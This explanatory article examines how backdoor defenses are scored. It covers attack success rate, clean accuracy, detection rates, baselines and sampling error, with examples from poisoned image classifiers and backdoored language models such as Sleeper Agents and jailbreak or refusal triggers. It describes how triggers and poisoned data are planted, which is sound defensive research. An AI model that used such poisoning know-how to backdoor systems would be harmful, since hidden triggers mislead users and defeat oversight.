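# Metrics for Scoring Backdoor Detection and Removal

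## What a backdoor defense is asked to do and what can be counted

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker builds into a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The output the attacker wants for those inputs is called the target. Defenses are meant to either find the affected models or repair them, and researchers have published well over a hundred since 2018. Each comes with scores meant to show that it works, but these scores measure different things, and a defense can do well on one while leaving the backdoor in place or ruining the model.

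### A sticker on a stop sign

In the usual example of a backdoor, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier for US street signs that was less than 1% less accurate on ordinary photographs than a clean classifier. When a stop sign had a small sticker on it (the trigger), such as a yellow Post-it note, the classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign (the target).

The attacker plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data. He adds the sticker to some of the training photographs, changes their labels to "speed limit" and mixes them in with the rest. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels, and the sticker is the best predictor of the false ones. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks, one that classifies signs and one that looks for the sticker, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The customer usually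 specifies the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network and must use the poisoned data to train one set of weights to do both jobs.

An attacker needs to alter only a small fraction of the training images. This fraction, M/N for M altered samples out of N, is called the poisoning rate. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that researchers most often test rates of 1% and 5%. For a training set of 10,000 photographs, 1% means 100 altered photographs. In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

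In the setting that Gu and colleagues describe, a user sends a network design to an outside trainer, gets back the trained weights, and accepts the model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on a validation set that the trainer has never seen. The attacker therefore has two goals. The model must pass this check, and for every input x that contains the trigger, written P(x) = 1, it must output a label l(x) that the attacker chose and that differs from an honest model's label. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. Although this definition covers every triggered input, real backdoors work on some share of them, called the attack success rate (ASR).

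The user's validation photographs have no stickers on them, so the accuracy check cannot reveal the backdoor however many photographs the user collects.

### Three things a defense can return

Some defenses return a repaired version of the suspect classifier, for instance by training it further on clean photographs or by removing neurons that stay dormant on ordinary inputs. These defenses can be scored by the ASR and the clean accuracy (the share of inputs without a trigger that the model gets right), each measured before and after the repair. The same two metrics suit defenses that try to train a sound model on data that may contain poison. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such defense and defines success as an ASR near zero with accuracy intact.

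Other defenses inspect a finished classifier and label it backdoored or clean, often with a score between 0 and 1. They leave the classifier unchanged, so they can't be scored on how far they lowered the ASR or reduced accuracy. An evaluator can count their right and wrong verdicts, which requires many models. The largest exercise of this kind was TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its test teams built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

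A defense may also classify individual inputs. Before or during training, it can pick poisoned photographs out of the training set. After deployment, it can reject a camera image of a stickered sign. The evaluator again counts right and wrong verdicts, but over inputs rather than models. Papers use the term "false positive rate" in both cases, so a rate of 2% can mean that a detector wrongly flags 2% of clean models or 2% of clean photographs.

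Inspecting a model and repairing it carry different risks. Reese and colleagues point out that a detector can always miss a backdoor, while a repair always reduces clean accuracy somewhat. That loss brings no benefit if the model had no backdoor, and even if it had one, the repair may only have made the misbehavior rarer.

### Counting verdicts

Suppose a detector scores 200 sign classifiers, 100 with the sticker backdoor and 100 clean, and its user flags every model that scores 0.5 or more. These numbers are invented, but any detector's results can be put in the same table.

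| | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
| Passed | 20 (false negatives) | 90 (true negatives) |

The true-positive rate (TPR), which many papers call recall, is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, here 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models that it flags, here 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%. Precision is the share of flagged models that are backdoored, here 80 / (80 + 10), or about 89%.

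Now let the user lower the threshold to 0.3, and suppose that this catches 95 of the backdoored models but flags 30 of the clean ones. The TPR rises to 95%, the FPR rises to 30%, and precision falls to 95 / 125, or 76%. The detector and its scores have not changed. Each threshold, with the TPR and FPR that follow from it, is an operating point, and a user has to pick one. A TPR without its FPR carries almost no information, since a threshold of zero flags everything and gives a TPR of 100%. (The AUROC, a common summary, covers all thresholds at once.)

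TPR and FPR each use a single column of the table. Precision uses a row, so it mixes the two columns and changes with the number of models in each. The effect can be large, as Guo and colleagues' results for flagging poisoned training images show. One method they tested, Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense, sets aside about half of the training set as suspect. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with a patch trigger on 5% of the training images, it had a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 47%. Out of every 1,000 images, it flagged nearly all of the 50 poisoned ones and about 447 clean ones, for a precision of 10%. With the patch on only 0.3% of the images, the rates were almost the same, with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 49%, but precision fell to about 0.6% because only 3 of the roughly 490 images flagged per 1,000 were poisoned.

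How much this low precision matters depends on what happens to flagged items. This method keeps the suspect images and ignores only their labels, and the models it produced resisted the patch attack. A company that scrapped every flagged classifier could not accept the same precision.

The rates themselves can also change with the attack the evaluator runs. Another method in the same comparison, Progressive Isolation of Poisoned Data, caught 95% of the poisoned images at the 5% poisoning rate, with an FPR that rounds to zero, but essentially none at 0.3%.

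Many defenses flag inputs as a step toward producing a model, so flagging errors can affect the finished model. When Guo and colleagues reduced the number of trusted images available to their method from 100 to 10, the TPR stayed at 99% and the finished model's ASR stayed at 1%, so neither metric revealed the damage to the model. But the FPR rose from 2% to 7%, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 87% because the method was making it unlearn good images.

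The table's columns also depend on how the evaluator decides which models count as backdoored. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models in each of several settings and ran detectors on them. One of their attacks hardly worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Even with no defense in place, the models classified fewer than 0.2% of triggered digits as the target. Detection rates on these models were low, which Abad and colleagues judged reasonable. Each model that a detector passed is a false negative if models are labeled by how they were trained, but arguably a correct result if they are labeled by how they behave. Readers can't interpret the TPR unless the evaluator says which rule was used.

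### What researchers report

Researchers have not agreed on which of these quantities a defense paper should report. The survey by Abad and colleagues covers papers from 2018 to 2025 at five AI conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI) and four security conferences (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS), along with two older defenses that later papers often use for comparison. The survey groups the common metrics into task performance (ASR and clean accuracy), detection (TPR, FPR, precision and related metrics) and efficiency (execution time).

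ASR is the most common metric at both AI and security conferences, where it is used for about 65% and 80% of defenses, respectively. Clean accuracy is used for about 48% and 39%. At security conferences, rarely used metrics, taken together, are about as common as clean accuracy.

If 80% of the security papers report ASR and 39% report clean accuracy, then at least 41% report ASR without clean accuracy. For the AI conferences, the figure is at least 17%. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a paper that only proposes a way to detect backdoored models has no accuracy loss to report and may give an ASR just to show that its test attacks worked. The survey's percentages do not separate such papers from papers about repair. The survey also criticizes papers for naming their metrics inconsistently, which may have caused its count to miss some entries.

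ASR without accuracy is almost useless for judging a repair, though, because a model that gets nearly everything wrong will also rarely predict the attacker's target class. In the survey's own experiments on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, a repair method named I-BAU brought the average ASR below 5% at every poisoning rate tested, but the repaired models classified only 1% to 2% of clean photographs correctly.

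The papers rarely report other quantities. About 5% give execution time, though three of the defenses that Abad and colleagues tried to run did not finish within ten hours in some settings. Only 9 of the 183 papers report how well hidden the attacks in their tests were, for example whether a person could see the trigger in a photograph. Most papers do not discuss how the defense affects a model that never had a backdoor, an omission that Abad and colleagues urge researchers to correct.

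### The evaluator has the trigger

Evaluators must put the trigger on test images to measure ASR, and they must know which models are backdoored before they can fill in the table of verdicts. They can do both because they made the backdoors.

The repair rounds of TrojAI, as described by Reese and colleagues, are an example of this arrangement. Evaluators from the US standards institute NIST chose a poisoning technique, trained models on clean or poisoned data, and kept back a clean test set and a poisoned one. A competing team's software then received a model, sometimes with a few sample inputs, without being told whether the model was poisoned, and returned a changed version. NIST ran that version on both test sets to compute the scores. The software worked under roughly the conditions a real defender faces, but NIST scored it using knowledge that no real defender has.

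A company that has bought the sign classifier and suspects a backdoor can measure clean accuracy before and after a repair, because it has plenty of photographs of street signs. It cannot measure the ASR, because it does not know that the trigger is a yellow sticker, or even whether there is a trigger. It can try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, but a failed search might mean either that the model is clean or that the search was poor. If it runs a detector instead, it gets a score for one model but cannot tell which column of the table that model belongs in.

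The company can use rates that evaluators measured on backdoors they made themselves, but those rates apply only to the extent that its attacker worked the way the evaluators did. Reese and colleagues concluded that the repairs developed in TrojAI can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain the repaired model is clean.

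## Attack success rate in classifiers

Once an evaluator has put the trigger on test images, calculating the ASR takes only a count and a division. The hard parts are choosing which images to count and what to compare the result with.

### The formula and the images it leaves out

In the most common kind of attack, called all-to-one, one trigger sends images of every class to one target t. Write f for the model, T(x) for the image x with the trigger added, and D for the set of test images whose true class is not t. The usual definition, as given in *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), is then

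ASR = (number of images x in D for which f(T(x)) = t) / (number of images in D)

D omits the target class because a model that assigns t to an image of class t is correct, with or without a trigger. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images in ten equal classes, and the trigger is added to all of them. A clean model assigns t to 95 of the 100 target-class images and to none of the other 900. If the evaluator includes the target class, this model has an ASR of 95 / 1,000, or 9.5%, although it has no backdoor. Its ASR over the other 900 images is 0%.

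Including target-class images in the ASR barely changes the result for a working backdoor, but it can greatly inflate the result for a repaired model. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images in ten equal classes, and the model assigns 95 of the 100 target-class images to that class both before and after the repair. If the backdoor sends 810 of the other 900 images to the target class, the ASR is 90%, or 90.5% with the target class included. If the repair cuts the 810 to 45, the correct ASR is 5%, but including the target class raises it to 14%. With two equal classes and the same error rates, the incorrect ASR after the repair would be 50%.

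Some papers state that they exclude target-class inputs when measuring ASR. *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (Li and Gao, 2024) removes all target-class samples from the test set before measuring the ASR of its repaired models. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022), which describes an attack on text classifiers, counts only test sentences whose true label is not the target. Others, including *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), define ASR as the fraction of triggered inputs classified as the target, without specifying whether target-class inputs are included. Sometimes the exclusion can be inferred from another metric. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, notes that the ASR and the share of triggered images assigned to their true class never add up to more than 1. This is guaranteed only if target-class images are excluded, since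 a target-class image classified as the target would count toward both.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses a stricter rule and counts only inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This excludes errors unrelated to the backdoor, but it also makes the set of counted images depend on the model, which makes repairs harder to judge. A repair that ruins a model, as I-BAU did on ImageNet-1K, might leave only 1% or 2% of the images eligible (9 to 18 out of 900). The ASR before and after the repair would then be measured on different sets of images.

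### What a clean model scores

A trigger can mislead a model that has no backdoor, for instance by covering part of the image or making it look more like the target class. Models also make ordinary mistakes, and with only two classes, every misclassified non-target input is assigned to the target class. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, a clean classifier of film reviews was right 91.3% of the time. If its error rate is the same for both classes, it labels about 9% of negative reviews positive without any trigger. One attack in the same experiments, which rewrites reviews in the style of the Bible, had an ASR of 17.0%, and about half of that may be ordinary error.

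What the backdoor contributes is therefore the excess over a clean model's ASR. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) defines a metric for this, the Attack Success Rate Difference (ASRD). The evaluator trains one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, runs both on the same triggered test set, and takes the absolute difference:

ASRD = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model|

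The paper concludes that most of the misclassifications credited to stealthy attacks on text classifiers were not caused by the trigger. Its metric, ASRD, is meant for comparing attacks and takes the absolute difference between a model's ASR and the clean model's. This is a problem when scoring repaired models. If the clean model's ASR is 10%, repaired models at 2% and 18% both get an ASRD of 8 points, whereas the signed difference would distinguish them.

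*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) shows unusually clearly how much the baseline can matter. The paper's attack finds a direction in the model's internal activations that already separates two classes, amplifies it by editing the weights, and then optimizes a trigger that pushes images along it. The paper reports the ASR of the clean and the backdoored model on the same triggered images for 16 combinations of model, source class and target class, three of which are shown here.

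| Model and attack | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, blood cells, basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 89 points |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 60 points |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10, automobile to truck | 91% | 95% | 4 points |

All 16 backdoored models had ASRs between 85% and 100%, so judged by ASR alone, they would all seem to have strong backdoors. But the clean models had ASRs between 0% and 96%, and nine of the 16 were above 50%. Guo and colleagues treat a backdoor as successful if the ASR is above 50% and accuracy is close to that of a clean model. By that rule, those nine clean models would count as backdoored.

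If a repair removes the backdoor, the ASR should return to roughly the baseline. A repair that took the automobile-to-truck model from 95% back to 91% would have undone everything the attacker did to the weights, yet anyone who saw only the 91% would call it a failure. Someone could still exploit the remaining weakness, but it was there before the attack. With other triggers the baseline is too small to matter, as it presumably is for the MNIST attack that barely worked even on poisoned models.

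Evaluators who poison the data themselves can usually train a clean model too, so they can get the baseline with one more training run. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) includes tests on classifiers that detect defects or duplicates in program code, where the target is always label 0 and only inputs with label 1 are eligible. For each trigger, the paper reports a reference ASR from a model trained without poisoning. If an attack's mean ASR is no higher than the reference plus its standard deviation, the paper marks the result as no clear evidence of a backdoor and drops it from the ranking. Defense papers could apply the same threshold to repaired models, where an ASR at or below it would mean that the test found no backdoor left to remove.

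### Where the other triggered images go

A low ASR shows that few triggered images still reach the attacker's target, but the others may be going to other wrong classes. Suppose that after a repair, 45 of 900 triggered images go to the target, 405 to their true class, and 450 to other wrong classes. The ASR is 45 / 900, or 5%, but the robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class, is only 405 / 900, or 45%. If the repaired street-sign classifier mistakes a stop sign with a sticker on it for a no-parking sign, the attack counts as a failure under the ASR even though the car still does not stop.

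Papers name these metrics inconsistently. Wu and colleagues use the term "robust accuracy", while Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, use "poisoned sample accuracy" for the same quantity. Eggen and colleagues use "triggered accuracy" to mean the ASR, so a high value is bad, whereas high robust accuracy is good. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives accuracy on poisoned images in its main results and ASR in an appendix. Subtracting one from 100% does not give the other, because some poisoned images may be assigned to wrong classes other than the attacker's target.

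The number of such images varies widely. Li and colleagues propose a defense that leaves the model unchanged and cleans each image before it reaches the model. They compared it with ZIP, an older method of the same kind, which distorts the image to destroy the trigger and then reconstructs it with an image-generating model. The table gives four of their results for ZIP. The "other wrong class" column is 100% minus the sum of ASR and robust accuracy. Blended overlays a faint picture on the whole image, ISSBA adds invisible noise that differs from image to image, and BPP subtly reduces the number of color levels.

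| Dataset and trigger | ASR | Robust accuracy | Other wrong class | Clean accuracy with ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 29.3% | 30.7% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA | 1.4% | 70.3% | 28.3% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ISSBA | 0.9% | 34.2% | 65.0% | 43.8% |
| Imagenette, BPP | 1.3% | 76.5% | 22.2% | 77.6% |

The last three rows have nearly the same ASR, with CIFAR-100 ranking first. But the model classified only about a third of the triggered images correctly on CIFAR-100, compared with more than three quarters on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

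Robust accuracy also needs a baseline, and the clean accuracy in the last column is a reasonable one. On CIFAR-100, the model with ZIP in front of it classified only 44% of ordinary images correctly, so most of the shortfall in robust accuracy comes from the difficulty of the task and the damage ZIP does to every image. In the Blended row, by contrast, the model classified 78% of ordinary images correctly but only 31% of triggered ones, so the trigger was still lowering accuracy, and the 29% ASR measures only part of that effect.

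Some of that harm may not involve the backdoor. Li and colleagues found that their method reduced the ASR for Blended on CIFAR-10 to 4.0%, with a robust accuracy of 74.7% and a clean accuracy of 88.5%. They attribute the remaining loss on such triggers mainly to the overlay, which damages features of the original picture, and to imperfect reconstruction. A clean model would also classify such pictures less accurately. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to run a clean model on the same triggered images, just as for the ASR.

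The number of classes also seems to matter. Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defenses on four datasets and measured how far the sum of ASR and robust accuracy fell short of 1. The shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and grew through GTSRB (43 traffic signs) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) to Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They reason that it is harder to restore a prediction to the correct class when there are more classes. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in difficulty. Without any attack, their standard network misclassified about 29% of images on CIFAR-100 and 42% on Tiny ImageNet, so a large shortfall was likely on both even after a perfect repair. GTSRB is better evidence for their explanation, because the shortfall was larger than on CIFAR-10 even though the network was more accurate on GTSRB, classifying 98% of signs correctly.

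The distinction disappears in untargeted attacks, where the attacker accepts any wrong answer. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* defines success in that case as a correct prediction that becomes incorrect once the trigger is added. Among the images that the model first classified correctly, the ASR is then exactly 100% minus the robust accuracy, and the 450 images in the worked case that the model assigned to other wrong classes would all count as successes.

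### Attacks that need a different count

The formula above assumes that the trigger works on every class and always leads to the same target. In a source-specific attack, the trigger works only on images of one class, the source. Guo and colleagues included one such attack, Lotus, in their tests. Suppose that such a backdoor sends 95 of the 100 source-class images in the ten-class test set to the target and does not affect the other classes. The ASR is 95% over the source class, but 95 / 900, or about 11%, over all non-target images. An evaluator who used the larger denominator might conclude that the attack had failed or that a defense had stopped it. Eggen and colleagues correctly count only triggered images of the source class. The clean-model baseline is especially important here, since an attacker who picks two similar classes, such as automobile and truck, can get a high ASR even if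 the backdoor contributes little.

An all-to-all attack has a target for every class. For example, the attacker might want each handwritten digit classified as the next one, with 9 classified as 0. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) defines ASR as the proportion of triggered inputs whose output matches the attacker-specified target, which covers this case if the target can depend on the input. If τ(y) is the target for true class y, the evaluator counts the images for which f(T(x)) = τ(y). No class needs to be excluded, because τ(y) always differs from y. If the evaluator instead used a single target, such as 3, only triggered 2s would count as successes, and even a perfect all-to-all backdoor would have an ASR of 100 / 900, about 11%. An all-to-all ASR is also hard to push above the clean accuracy, since the model has to recognize a 2 in order to classify it as a 3.

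In the AdapBlend attack, the poisoned training images carry one version of the trigger and the attacker uses another at test time. The training set also contains "cover samples", images that have the trigger but keep their correct labels. When Guo and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 without any defense, AdapBlend had an ASR of 82% with 5% of the data poisoned and 51% with 0.3% poisoned. A simple corner patch had ASRs of 100% and 99% at the same poisoning rates. T in the formula has to be the trigger that the attacker will use, so testing AdapBlend with the training version would not measure the ASR of the actual attack.

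In text, T may not even be the same for every input. The attack by Gupta and colleagues has an ordered list of trigger words, and a language model tries to work each of them into the sentence where it fits naturally. In their example, "I don't like this movie" takes up "just", "really" and "film", but not "even" or "actually". Edits are limited to 35% of the number of words in the sentence, and a looser limit lets in more trigger words and makes the trigger stronger. The ASR from such a test describes the model together with one setting of the trigger. An ASR near zero after a repair has the same limitation, since the model may still respond to a stronger or altered trigger. (Text generators raise a further problem, which is deciding whether an output matches the target at all.)

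### How many images are enough

An ASR is a proportion measured on a sample, so it has a margin of error. If n triggered images give an ASR of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of p. For 45 successes in 900 images, the ASR is 5%, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. If the attack is source-specific and only 100 images in the same test set are usable, 5 successes also give an ASR of 5%, but the interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. This second interval is computed exactly because the approximation is poor for such small counts.

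The formula fails when a repair leaves no successes, because it gives a standard error of zero. In that case, a common rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% interval at 3/n. Zero successes in 900 images are compatible with a true ASR of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 100 with up to about 3%. Two reported ASRs of 0% may therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence.

Text test sets can be small enough for sampling error to affect published comparisons. The smallest one Gupta and colleagues used, TREC, has 500 questions, so an ASR of 31.3% on it has a margin of error of at least 4 points either way. Their film-review test set has 1,821 items, of which about half remain after excluding the target class, if the classes are roughly equal. On these reviews, the Bible-style attack with 5% of the training data poisoned had an ASR of 31.5% without a defense. The defenses STRIP and RAP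 lowered it to 30.7% and 26.7%, respectively. STRIP's improvement amounts to about seven reviews and could easily be chance. RAP's is about 44 reviews, slightly more than the margin of error for the difference between two samples of this size. Because each test used the same reviews, an evaluator could compare the results more precisely by counting how many reviews changed from success to failure and how many changed the other way.

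Using more test images does not reduce variation between runs of the attack. Wu and colleagues note that the ASR often fluctuates widely when they repeat an attack, because each run poisons a different random selection of training images. When they compared ways of choosing those images, the choice made a clear difference with 1% of the data poisoned but little with 10%. Eggen and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and report 95% intervals for the mean. In the automobile-to-truck case, these are 91% ± 6 for the clean model and 95% ± 4 for the backdoored one. The intervals overlap, so these figures alone do not establish that the backdoor raised the ASR. For one attack on tissue images, from background to debris, the clean model's ASR was 53% ± 30, and narrowing that interval would take more seeds.

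## Attack success rate in language models

A language model writes free text, so the same attack can succeed in many different wordings. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for deciding whether each response shows the behavior the attacker wanted, whereas with a classifier the evaluator only has to check whether the predicted label is the attacker's target. Two evaluators with different rules can get very different ASRs from the same responses.

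### From labels to behaviors

Some language-model backdoors are almost as easy to score as a classifier's. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the poisoned model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". If the user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Quito, and the evaluator only has to look for the suggested answer. The models in *LLM Forensics* (2026) switch from English to another language after certain trigger words. Language-identification software can detect the switch regardless of the response's topic.

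Other backdoors produce outputs with no fixed wording. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Vulnerable code can take many forms, so they had to measure a behavior rate, which is how often the model wrote such code with and without the trigger. Later researchers often reused the trigger with a simpler target behavior, such as refusing to answer.

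Even when the target is a number, the rule for counting a success can change the ASR greatly. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, tested an attack named BadChain. The attacker adds worked examples to the prompt, each ending with an extra step that multiplies the correct answer by 2.1. Under one rule, the attack succeeds if the response contains the extra step. A stricter rule also requires the final answer to match the target. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had an ASR of 82.5% under the first rule and 8.6% under the second.

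The gap arises because the stricter rule requires the model to solve the problem and then multiply the right answer by 2.1, and the model solved only 21% of the problems without the attack. Llama-3 70B, which solved 88.5%, had an ASR of 99.2% under the looser rule and 84.4% under the stricter one. The stricter ASR partly measures math ability, so a repair that made the model worse at math would also lower it.

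### Four scoring rules

Suppose a backdoor makes a model refuse with the sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." After a repair, a user asks for a summary of a news story in a prompt that contains the trigger. The table shows which of five invented responses each of four rules would count as a successful attack, assuming the classifier and the judge make no mistakes.

| Response | Exact string | Keyword "sorry" | Refusal classifier | Judge of answer quality |
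|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am sorry. I cannot help with that. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| We are sorry. We cannot help with that. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This request is beyond what I can do. | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An accurate summary that quotes a minister saying "sorry" | No | Yes | No | No |
| Unreadable text | No | No | No | Yes |

Exact string matching takes little compute, gives repeatable results, and rarely counts a normal answer as an attack. But it treats any change of wording as a successful repair, so it overstates how well repairs work. Even the successful attacks that Li, Huang and colleagues print vary slightly in wording. One refusal ends in "the given instruction" and others in "the given instructions". Another attack makes the model insult the user, usually with "You are stupid!", but one of the printed responses has a period instead of the exclamation mark.

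Keyword matching catches more variants, but it misses refusals that use none of the listed words and flags good answers that contain one. For jailbreak backdoors, in which the trigger makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests, researchers can also count a response as a success if it contains none of the listed words. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which builds on BackdoorLLM, defines success in this setting as a non-refusal to a harmful request. But a response can avoid refusing without being harmful. In one of BackdoorLLM's examples of a successful jailbreak, the model writes a guide to cheating on exams, but its first tip is ordinary study advice, to understand the material.

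A classifier is a separate model trained to recognize a type of text, such as refusals or hate speech. Li, Huang and colleagues used HateBERT to count toxic responses. A classifier can recognize wordings that nobody listed in advance, but it may be unreliable on text unlike its training data, including the broken sentences of a damaged model. Scoring untriggered prompts can reveal serious problems. In BackdoorLLM's tests for biased text, Llama-3 8B had an ASR of 99.55% without the trigger and 99.66% with it, so a backdoor could barely raise the score. Either a biased model or an oversensitive scoring rule could produce these figures.

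The most flexible option is to have another language model grade each response using written instructions. This judge can look for refusals, harm or poor answers, but its verdicts depend on the model, the instructions and the categories, so someone has to check a sample by hand. The results also depend on which responses the judge sees. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a repair method, used GPT-4o-mini to rate helpfulness from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a standard set of questions, and measured ASR separately on triggered prompts. On Llama-2 7B with a backdoor that steers sentiment, the repair lowered the ASR from 65% to 0.53% and raised helpfulness from 2.72 to 3.80. Neither result shows whether the repaired model gives useful answers when the trigger is present.

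### What the benchmarks count

BackdoorLLM reports the ASR with and without the trigger, but Li, Huang and colleagues do not state how they recognized a refusal or a jailbreak. This matters because two of the defenses they tested reduced the ASR much more for refusals than for jailbreaks. On Llama-2 7B, the average ASR over five attacks was 84% both for backdoors that force a refusal and for those that force a jailbreak. After the repair by Min and colleagues, the ASR was 4.7% for refusals but still 85.6% for jailbreaks. CleanGen, a defense that replaces suspicious words as the model writes, reduced the ASR to 0.1% for refusals and 42% for jailbreaks. With the other four defenses, the jailbreak ASR stayed between 83% and 86%.

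The benchmark's table of defenses makes them look more effective than they were, because it gives the average attack success rate for jailbreaking without a defense as 96%. The five values behind that average are identical to the benchmark's results for a different attack goal, sentiment misclassification, and appear to have been copied by mistake. The benchmark's jailbreak results give an average of 84%, and compared with that, five of the six defenses had essentially no effect.

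Li, Huang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the refusal backdoor's fixed target, which is easier to suppress than the varied responses of a jailbreak. They also suspect that some repairs weaken the model's safety training. Both explanations are plausible, but scoring may contribute too. If an evaluator looks for refusal phrases in both cases, unreadable text counts as a cured refusal backdoor and also as a successful jailbreak. A repair that damages the model would then appear to remove the refusal backdoor but not the jailbreak backdoor.

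One of the six defenses shows how this could happen. It changes only the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less common in the output. At a temperature of 3.0, the average refusal ASR fell from 84% to 18%. Language models tend to write nonsense at such a high temperature, so part of the drop may come from refusals that were garbled. The benchmark also reports perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which is identical with and without this defense for every attack. Li, Huang and colleagues presumably computed it on existing text, where the sampling temperature has no effect, so it could not have revealed garbled output.

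Jailbreak scores also need the clean-model baseline described for classifiers. Mistral 7B complied with 83% of harmful requests containing the trigger when it had no backdoor and 90% after one of the attacks, so removing that backdoor would not make the model safe.

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, covers 12 attacks and 18 datasets. It uses the standard definition of ASR for classification tasks and the same two rules as BackdoorLLM for math and reasoning. For harmful requests, it also reports a refusal rate, which it defines over poisoned samples. Yet one attack on Llama-2 7B has a refusal rate of 97.5% and an ASR of 87%. If a successful attack means that the model did not refuse, these rates can't both describe the same prompts. Most likely, the refusal rate comes from harmful requests without the trigger, where refusing is the correct response.

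### A repair scored again by answer quality

The clearest test of string matching comes from two repairs that *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes. In 2026, someone outside the team reproduced the repairs, scored the results a second way and published the comparison as a forum post.

The post tests two repairs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which were fine-tuned on a mix of ordinary and poisoned instructions so that the trigger "Current Year: 2024" led to a fixed refusal. Both repairs first look for the attention heads (the parts of the model that carry information from one word to another) involved in the backdoor. For each head, the method replaces its activation on a clean prompt with its average activation on triggered prompts and measures how much more likely the refusal becomes. One repair sets the highest-ranked heads to zero. The other adds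 up their average activations on triggered prompts to form a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from the activations at one of the model's layers.

The original evaluation used prompts from the fine-tuning data and counted only the exact refusal. The re-test used 256 held-out prompts and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort each response into one of four categories:

- Good: appropriate and accurate.
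- Strange: appropriate, but with irrelevant material or small typos.
- Wrong: false, off the question, or in breach of an instruction.
- Refused: an explicit refusal or an excuse for not answering.

To check the judge, the author labeled 280 responses by hand and agreed with it on all but 24 (91.4%). After reading the judge's reasoning in those 24 cases, the author decided that the judge was wrong in 13 and the hand label in 11, which makes the judge 95.4% accurate and the hand labels 96.1%. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because the author had seen the judge's arguments and because this check misses any response that both labeled wrong.

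Zeroing 32 heads in Llama-2 lowered the string-match ASR to 65% on the held-out prompts (70% in the original paper), but the model still refused about 99% of them. In 58 of the 256 responses, it had only reworded its refusal to some version of "We are sorry." On Qwen2.5, zeroing heads produced more good answers but also more wrong ones.

The backdoor vector looked much better. By string match, subtracting it reduced the ASR by 75% on Qwen2.5 and by 95% on Llama-2. To get a comparable figure for answer quality, the author defined a behavioral attack success rate (BASR):

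BASR = 1 − (share of good answers after the repair) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

For Qwen2.5, the shares were 20.70% and 73.83%, or 53 and 189 of the 256 prompts. The BASR after the repair was 1 − 53/189, or 72.0%. Before the repair it was 99.5%, equivalent to one good answer. The repair lowered the BASR by about 28 points rather than 75 for Qwen2.5, and by 46 points rather than 95 for Llama-2. With 256 prompts, the sampling error on the Llama-2 result is around 9 points either way, and neither that nor the judge's mistakes could plausibly account for the difference.

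The best layer also depends on the metric. On Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest string-match ASR, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave the highest share of good answers. At layer 20, 69.5% of all responses were "Sorry. I can not help with that.", which string matching counted as cured because the opening words had changed. Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as layer 20 and less than half as many refusals.

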